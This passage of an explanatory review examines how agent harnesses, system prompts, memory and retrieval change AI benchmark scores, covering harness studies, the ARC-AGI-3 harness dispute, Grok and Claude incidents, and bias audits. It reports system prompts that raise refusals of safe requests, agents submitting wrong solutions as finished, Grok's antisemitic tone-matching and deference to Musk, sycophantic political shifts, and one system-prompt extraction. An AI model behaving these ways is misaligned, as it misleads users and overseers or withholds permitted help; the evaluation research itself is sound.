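| Zhang and colleagues: 3 models, 3 harnesses | 16.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Yao and colleagues: 8 models, 7 harnesses | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 | about 1 |

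With finished products, the harness and the model matter about equally, and the interaction between them matters most. Some of that interaction is noise, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. They also chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested it on others. The average score differed by no more than 0.14 points from using one harness for every model, so most of the apparent advantages did not carry over to the other tasks.

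The gaps between harnesses are wider for the share of tasks completed in full. GLM-5.3 averaged 68.6 in Codex and 70.3 in OpenCode, but it fully completed 22% of tasks in Codex and 36% in OpenCode. Choosing a harness for each model also helped more on this measure, by about 2.6 points.

Qwen's collapse in Goose shows how a pairing of model and harness can fail. Qwen kept calling tools named "read" or "read_file", which Goose does not have, while other models read the files through the command line. Qwen's calls to the missing tools appeared in only 33 of the 261 transcripts inspected, so they can't account for the whole gap. In other tasks, Qwen worked out the right decisions but never wrote the plan it needed to carry them out.

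Which of two harnesses gives the higher score can depend on the benchmark. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 77 everyday digital tasks, and the model passed 32% in Codex, 22% in Goose and 13% in Qwen Code. In Harness-Bench, the same model did slightly better in Goose than in Codex.

### Comparing a new harness with a simple rerun

An agent's score changes from run to run even when the harness stays the same. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared this variation with the effect of changing the harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same harness also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%.

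The total scores were close too. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 445 easier tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

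They did find two large effects, both involving OpenCode:

- With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set. When a reply hit the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not, which probably explains part of the gap.
- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, in two separate runs. On the larger set the same two harnesses were less than two points apart.

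Small tests can easily miss real differences between harnesses. With 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would be enough to detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. Even with 445 tasks, a single run can suggest a harness effect that another run doesn't show. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other on its first run through the larger set, but on the second run two of them differed by a statistically significant 3.4 points.

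These results also cast some doubt on Zhang and colleagues' grid. At the rerun rates Liu and Han measured on the larger set, two runs over 100 tasks would typically differ by about two points. None of the grid's nine pairs of runs differs by more than one point, so the grid probably makes the scores look steadier than they are. The harnesses may also have lowered the models' scores. GPT-5.4 reached only 63.5% in the full harness, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored roughly 63% to 68% across both of Liu and Han's task sets. Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues limited each run to 50 steps and each reply to 4,096 tokens.

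METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, measures each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. Critics suspected that METR's figures were too low because it did not use the AI companies' own products as harnesses. METR tested this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by repeatedly resampling its results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple ReAct harness in 50.7% of the samples, which is effectively a tie. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in METR's more elaborate Triframe harness in only 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

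The products may have been at a disadvantage, since people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might work better in that harness.

### Tokens and money

The choice of harness can affect token use more than pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was even borderline significant. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, roughly 1.1 million compared with 28,000 for one of the models.

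The figure of 40 is probably far too high. Goose's total works out at around 750 tokens per turn, although an agent normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history every time it calls the model. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a single number that the harness reports, but added up the prompt, output and cached tokens for the other two. They consider the ratio robust, yet in Harness-Bench OpenCode used only about 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose.

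A smaller problem is that the study's breakdown of failures lists 17 solved tasks for Goose with MiniMax M2.5, while the published pass rate implies 19. Using the breakdown would widen the largest gap from 8 points to 10. The breakdown also shows that harnesses with similar scores can fail differently. OpenHands-SDK was the only harness whose agents submitted wrong solutions as finished, which happened 14 times in 100 runs. OpenCode's agents ran out of time more often, so the two harnesses would need different kinds of supervision.

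Liu and Han calculated each run's cost from its token counts and a single price list per model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while OpenCode sends 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But the harness that sends the fewest of these tokens per step is not always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

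### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most in the harnesses they compared. In three of the comparisons, one harness lacked something useful. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness had no retries or checks, Lewis's control could not free up space, and the generalist harness on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had no tools made for the benchmark. The products that Liu and Han tested all let a model read, edit and test code reliably, and further features added little to the score.

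Budgets determine whether a missing feature matters. Lewis's package made a big difference in a small context window and very little in a large one. METR checked for a similar problem by giving Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the result barely changed. Time limits can also create gaps if one harness is slower than another.

Longer tasks give a harness more chances to lose information or repeat mistakes, which fits OpenCode's 14-point lead on the hardest coding tasks and its near-tie on the rest. But length alone isn't enough to create a gap. METR found no clear difference between properly working harnesses, even though its tests include tasks that take people hours.

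Stronger models also seem less affected by an awkward harness. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. The choice of models also matters because a study that includes weak and strong models will find a large model effect. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, in two harnesses each on 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the models' effects spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the harnesses' effects. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, since their three models were nearly equal.

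A leaderboard gap of less than about five points between two strong models is weak evidence that one is better if they ran in different harnesses, even good ones. If one of the harnesses was improvised or never tested with the model it ran, even a 15-point gap may not be evidence of any difference between the models.

### Finding out whether the model or the harness failed

A low score doesn't tell an evaluator what to fix. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, propose a method for narrowing it down. (They are a different team from the one behind the three-by-three grid.) They ran up to four models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task, and analysed 52,168 trajectories in all. The method has four steps:

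1. Record whether each attempt ended normally and left something the grader could read, even if it was wrong. Call this *U*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its average is the valid completion rate.
2. Multiply *U* by the attempt's score *S*, between 0 and 1, and average the results. This gives credit only for work that the agent finished properly.
3. Divide that average by the same model's result in its best harness on that benchmark, then average over the benchmarks. The result is called Fit. A Fit of 80 means that the model achieved 80% of its best result on average.
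4. Compare each pair's valid completion rate with what the model's and the harness's averages would predict. This is the same subtraction as for GLM-5.1 above, and what is left over belongs to the pairing.

The first step also suggests where to look for the fault. If runs end abnormally, the evaluator should check for timeouts, malformed tool calls and poor error recovery. If they end normally but leave nothing to grade, the problem is probably in how the agent submits its work. If they end normally and leave work to grade but still score badly, the evaluator has to read the transcripts to see how the agent planned and acted.

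OpenCode had the best Fit overall, but the best harness depended on the model and the benchmark. On VitaBench, a test of customer services, MiniMax M3 scored between 45% and 51% in all four harnesses. On LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over a very long context, the same model scored 13% in one harness and 87% in another. On 45 coding tasks, MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview by 63% to 32% in OpenCode but lost by 31% to 36% in Codex. With four attempts per task, MiniMax's lead in OpenCode is much too large to be rerun noise, though DeepSeek's lead in Codex is small.

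Kimi K2.7's results on ClawMark, a set of simulated multi-day projects, show both the use and the limits of the method.

| Harness | Valid completion rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 58.7 |
| Codex | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi | 99% | 11.9 |

Kimi K2.7 scored 70 in OpenCode, so it can clearly do much of this work. Codex and Pi can support the work too, since MiniMax M3 scored 58 in Codex and 63 in Pi. The problem must therefore lie in how Kimi K2.7 works with those two harnesses. Crashes don't explain it, because nearly every run ended properly.

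Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then searched the transcripts for replies that contained neither an action nor any text, even though the model's reasoning included a plan to act. They found at least one such reply in 40.5% of attempts in Pi, 6.75% in Codex and none in the other two. Within each harness, the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so the empty replies can't explain a loss of more than 45 points, and the cause is still unknown.

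## Should every model be tested in the same harness? The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

An evaluator who wants to rank models can run them all in one shared harness or run each with the software its developer designed for it. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in a shared harness and 99.9% with its developer's own memory features switched on. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, had insisted on a shared harness when it released ARC-AGI-3 in March. It began publishing both kinds of result after a dispute with OpenAI.

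### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so a player has to remember what worked. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

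The games belong to three sets:

- **Public:** 25 games that anyone can play and study.
- **Semi-private:** 55 games that ARC Prize uses for its official scores. The companies that serve the models receive these games during a test, so there is a small risk of a leak.
- **Fully private:** 55 games for ARC Prize's competition.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a typical successful first-time player finished a level in *h* actions and the model took *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 115%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

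Suppose a model finishes the first three levels of a six-level game and takes twice as many actions as the human player on each. It earns 25% on each level. Those levels carry 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 of the game's 21 weight points, so its score for the game is 0.25 × 6/21, or about 7%. If it had matched the human's efficiency, it would have scored 29%. A harness that makes a model slower to learn can therefore cut its score by three quarters even if the model completes the same levels.

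### Why ARC Prize chose a generic harness

ARC Prize gave every model the same short system prompt and no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this testing without a harness, but the software that shows the board and submits the moves is itself a minimal harness. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

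ARC Prize wants to know whether a model can handle a problem that nobody prepared it for. Someone who has studied the games can build part of the solution into a harness, and the score then measures the designer's intelligence as well as the model's. To demonstrate the extreme case, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. A designer can also help the model more subtly, for example by suggesting strategies or picking tools that suit the games.

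### The Duke University test

ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested them on all 25. A team from Duke University built one that let the model write Python code to search the history of its moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both times. ARC Prize concluded that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the 97.1% and 0% as results on a known game and an unfamiliar one.

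That reading doesn't fit the rest of ARC Prize's account. The three target games were LS20, FT09 and VC33, and the researchers had no access to the full public set at the time, so TR87 was apparently as new to them as BP35. If so, the 97.1% on TR87 and the 0% on BP35 are evidence that a harness can help on a game its designers have never seen, but doesn't always. Two games are too few to show which outcome is more common.

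*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, describes a simpler harness, a coding agent in which the model uses code to search a complete log of every board and action. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% across all 25 public games. The team could have studied those games by then, so the score doesn't show how well the harness would do on hidden ones.

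But the log also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 five attempts in a row at the same dungeon. Its best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The team wrote separate instructions for NetHack but kept the same method of remembering, so the method isn't useful only for ARC-AGI-3.

### The two settings OpenAI changed

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed much of the model's poor play on two features of ARC Prize's harness:

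1. **It discarded private reasoning after every action.** Private reasoning is the working text that a model produces before its visible reply. On the next turn, the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again.
2. **It dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.** One board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 boards would fill that space. In a long game, the model lost its early moves as well as its reasoning.

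OpenAI wrote its own harness. Like ChatGPT and Codex, it kept the private reasoning and used what OpenAI calls compaction, summarising long conversations instead of cutting off the start. On the public set, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

This is good evidence that the generic harness was limiting the model's performance. It doesn't show which setting mattered more, because OpenAI published scores only for the two together. It also doesn't show whether other companies' models would gain as much. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens rather than characters, but this probably made little difference, since each cell of a board is roughly one token for its models.

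OpenAI adds that it had already traced at least one other surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning. ARC Prize had studied 160 replays from earlier models to find the models' failings, but a model that keeps forgetting its plans because the harness drops its reasoning can look much like one that cannot plan.

### Was GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5?

Five days before OpenAI's post, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record score of 30.2% for Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with that score, but the two scores came from different games and different harnesses. Claude Opus 5's score is official, so it comes from the semi-private set, and ARC Prize was using only the generic harness at the time.

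Claude Opus 5 can also score far higher in another harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run over 25 games, the same number as in the public set, in a harness built on PRO-LONG. Strands Agents makes the software it was testing, so it had a reason to present that software at its best.

| Model | Set | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | ARC Prize's generic harness | 7.8% |
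| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | ARC Prize's generic harness | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's generic harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and compaction | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Strands Agents', with coding tools | 99.95% |

Only the first two rows compare the models on the same games in the same harness, and there Claude Opus 5 is well ahead. Nobody can adjust the 38.3% to make it comparable, because it is unclear which sets of games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores in the generic harness fit the first description better.

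### ARC Prize's reply

ARC Prize first defended its standard set-up as the fair way to compare models. The Decoder reports that its co-founder François Chollet then accepted general-purpose API settings, provided that a company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use them. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

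ARC Prize first applied the new rule in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced that ARC Prize would publish two labelled results from then on. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context, which for Astra means keeping its private reasoning and using compaction. It doesn't give the model coding tools, so it is much closer to the Standard harness than PRO-LONG is.

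These are Astra's scores on the semi-private set, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
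| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

More effort generally helped in the Standard harness, yet Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize ran each setting once, so luck may explain some of the nearly 18-point gap, but the difference would have a standard error of only about 8 points even if each game's result varied as much as these averages allow. One possible explanation is that without private reasoning the model thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does more of that thinking in private and then loses it. The run with no reasoning also cost the most of the twelve, as one would expect if the model wrote long replies.

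In the bottom row, the score rose by more than 60 points with the Provider Adapter even though reasoning was switched off, which should leave little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

### Labels that get lost

News coverage soon put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as if the new model had improved by 92 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and that its own earlier coverage had made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge gain in under two months and comes from the model rather than the harness.

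ARC Prize's *Results* page makes the mistake easy to repeat because it lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column, with no column for the harness. By 20 November, it also listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Readers need to check which harness produced each of these scores before comparing it with any score from July.

### Which harness fits which claim

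The Standard harness shows how well models perform under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well each one performs with the memory features its developer built for it. Neither result is a model's "true" score, and the dispute was largely about which result people wanted to know.

ARC Prize argues that a shared harness is fair, but the same software can handicap some models more than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when a harness discards that reasoning. The larger studies measured this interaction between model and harness. The Decoder also reported a complaint that ARC Prize had used an older kind of API that lacked features already available for Claude. If that is right, the conditions were already unequal.

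The comparison with people raises a similar difficulty, because ARC Prize aims to give humans and machines the same test, but people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize replies that a model can write down whatever it will need later, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with notes. Astra learned to do this fairly well, recording positions, rules and planned moves in a shorthand that it made up as it played.

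A better argument for keeping the Standard harness is that it still separates strong systems. Astra's scores in it range from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort, while all six Provider Adapter scores are within about three points of each other. When nearly every result is close to 100%, it's hard to tell from the benchmark which model is better.

OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use the model. That is right for a claim about ChatGPT or Codex, and a reasonable starting point for a claim about what a model can do. But testing this way gives each company a reason to tune its "general" settings with the benchmark in mind. Even if outsiders confirm that every customer has access to a setting, they can't easily check why the company developed it.

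Hidden games help with this. ARC Prize ran the Provider Adapter itself on the semi-private set, so a harness containing solutions to the public games would not have helped. Hidden games protect less against a harness that suits the format, since all the games share the same grid and controls. An evaluator can test for that by trying the harness on an unrelated task, as Fox and colleagues did with NetHack.

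Too little elicitation causes the opposite error, a misleadingly low score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% in ARC Prize's official test. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 24.0% as an ordinary coding agent and 41.2% with the full log. Those runs used the public games, coding tools and a different limit on actions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. Still, 0.4% was far below the limit of what the model could learn.

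The number of attempts also affects the score. With the log, GPT-5.5's average rose from 41.2% for a single run to 60.1% when Fox and colleagues counted the best of five runs on each game. ARC Prize reports a single run, which is a fair way to estimate typical performance but can miss what the model can do occasionally.

Before claiming that a model *cannot* do something, especially something dangerous, an evaluator should therefore test it in the best harness available. METR's comparison suggests that this may not be the developer's own. Tuning is much less of a worry here, because a person who wanted to misuse the model could also tune a harness. A shared harness is the better default for ranking models, but the evaluator should run the leading models in a second harness before treating a small lead as real.

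## What do system prompts and other hidden context change?

A language model's reply depends on everything in its context, so text that the user never sees can change the answer. The ARC-AGI-3 dispute was about how much of a model's own earlier text the harness should keep, but text in the context also comes from companies, tool makers and web pages.

For fixed weights *θ*, the model gives each possible reply *y* a probability:

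P(*y* | *s*, *d*, *m*, *r*, *u*; *θ*)

Here *s* is the system prompt, *d* the tool descriptions, *m* stored memory, *r* retrieved pages and other tool results, and *u* what the user typed. A test of safety, bias or honesty usually varies only *u* and keeps the other four fixed, often leaving them empty. Its score is an average for that one setting, and the same model weights can produce a different average in another setting.

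The four hidden parts reach the model by different routes:

- **System prompt:** Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, describe it as a stack of layers. The model's developer writes the first layer, and a company that builds a product on the model adds its own. Each usually sees only what it wrote.
- **Memory:** the product saves facts from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones.
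- **Retrieved pages:** search results enter the context like any other tool result.
- **Tool descriptions:** each tool comes with a short explanation of what it does and how to call it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* notes that small changes to these explanations can alter what a model accomplishes, and that a supplier can change a tool after someone has vetted it.

Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's request, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. Including "never delete files" in the system prompt makes deletion less likely, while removing write access through the harness prevents it. Asking the model for its system prompt is an unreliable way to learn the contents, because some prompts include instructions to keep them confidential.

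### Three Grok incidents

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why companies find it hard to replace business software. VentureBeat printed xAI's explanation that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not say who made the change or what the new text was. Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" was to blame, but that reply is not evidence, since the claim could have come from posts on X.

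The second incident began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, when an update to Grok's code brought back a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI disabled it after 16 hours. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour persisted. They traced it to three instructions: to be blunt and not worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

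None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The harmful context therefore came from both the prompt and the thread, so a tester who tried the instructions only on polite questions could easily have missed the problem. The ablations are evidence that the behaviour depended on those lines, but another model might have followed them without praising Hitler, so the weights may also have contributed. xAI had promised in May to publish Grok's prompts. A published prompt helps only if it matches the text that reaches the model, and in July an update elsewhere in the code changed that text.

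The influence of the weights was clearer a few days later. In *Grok*, a post on his programming blog, Willison (2025) asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The visible reasoning showed that Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". In another user's run, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

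Grok 4's system prompt, which Willison obtained by asking the model for it, told the model to look for sources from all sides and did not mention Musk. xAI later explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. This tendency came from the weights, but it depended on a search tool and probably on the line in the prompt that says xAI built Grok. Someone who collected only the one-word answers would have seen some inconsistency but not the reason for it.

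xAI's remedy was another line in the prompt, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. A prompt change leaves the weights as they were, so the habit could return wherever the line is missing. xAI also reported that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", the name Grok had called itself during the July incident. Retrieval had turned an old failure into context for a new one.

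### Anthropic's post-mortems

Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when its Claude models performed worse for users. The first, from September 2025, concerns the infrastructure that serves the models, not the text they receive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bugs occurred intermittently during August and early September, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. User complaints at first looked like normal variation. An evaluator who ran a benchmark in that hour could have got a lower score than one who ran it a month earlier with the same model name, prompt and harness. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

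The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026 and is closer to the subject of hidden context. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- **4 March to 7 April:** Claude Code's default reasoning effort was medium instead of high, to shorten long waits. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results in exchange for much less delay.
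- **26 March to 10 April:** when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. A bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, much as GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again in ARC Prize's generic harness.
- **16 to 20 April:** a new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task required more.

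Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation, give its size or say whether 3% means percentage points. With so many lines and several evaluations, the largest of many small differences is often partly luck, although seeing the same drop in two models makes that less likely. If the true loss was about three points, it could easily go undetected in a single run, as small differences between harnesses can.

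None of the three changes affected the API, so an outside evaluator who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that users complained for weeks, and that Anthropic at first implied they were largely to blame. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder for its engineers to find. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more staff use the public version.

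### Does it matter where the instruction stands?

Companies' accounts of their own failures are hard to check, but researchers can deliberately change the context while keeping the weights fixed. Neumann and colleagues tested whether a model treats people differently depending on where it learns who the user is. They stated the user's identity, one of 50 such as Christian, socialist or union leader, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Six models then described all 50 groups to each user, and a classifier scored how negative each description was.

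For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between its most and least negative descriptions across audiences, then averaged the gaps. The table shows the average gap with the identity in the system prompt minus the average with it in the user's message.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
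| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model said that centrists preserve an exploitative status quo. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model said that centrists lack courage. When the same identities appeared in the user's message instead, the model gave both users a similar, neutral description.

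Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to position, but the wording changed too. The system prompt named the user's identity and then asked the model to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That extra request might slant a model's answers wherever it appeared. The experiment is good evidence that a line the user can't see can slant what a model says about other people, but weak evidence that position alone does so. The same problem affects a second test, in which the models ranked cases for scarce resources such as donated organs. In five of the six models, the system prompt moved the rankings further from the default than the user's message did.

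### Refusing more is different from judging better

Safety tests often count refusals, and a system prompt can raise the count without making the model any better at recognising danger. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception and memory. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, then:

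*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the model is better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. The average *c* was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with those that favoured refusing, and every model shifted in the same direction. Differences in *d′* were smaller and less consistent. Its average was 2.46 with prompts that favoured answering and 2.25 with those that told the model to rely on evidence. More detailed instructions made models readier to refuse without reliably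 improving their judgement.

Suppose *d′* stays at 2.4 while *c* falls from 0.553 to 0.302. The model's refusal rate then rises from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% for safe ones. A benchmark containing only unsafe requests would show an eight-point gain in safety but not the extra refusals of safe requests.

The study provides less evidence about the strongest models. Ten open models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30. The calculation also counts every response other than a refusal as a failure, even when the model responds to a dangerous request with a safe alternative.

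### Political answers depend on the prompt and on who asks

In the refusal study, the choice of model affected both *d′* and *c* much more than the prompt did. Political tests can give the opposite result. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with no persona and with 12 political personas, ranging from moderate to radical. Each model answered 70 questions ten times in each condition, giving 63,700 responses in total. The persona accounted for 88% of the variance on the economic scale and 93% on the social scale, while the model accounted for less than 3% on either.

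The personas account for a large share of the variance partly because Bućan and colleagues wrote them to cover the political spectrum, as they acknowledge. An earlier audit they cite kept the persona fixed, varied the wording of the questions, and attributed more than 90% of the variance to the model. As in the harness studies, these percentages depend on what the experimenters chose to vary. A more informative result is that no model kept its own political position when given a persona. Refusals stayed near 1% even when the prompt explicitly allowed them. But the models were told to play a role, so their answers are weak evidence of the political slant of a product that gives no such instruction.

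Much smaller changes in context can also change a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied only what users said about themselves, across six models and 30,990 responses. When users stated no identity, all six models leaned left. When users identified as conservative Republicans, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved right of centre. This is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, so it bears on honesty as well as bias. A single questionnaire with no stated identity would have recorded only the leftward lean.

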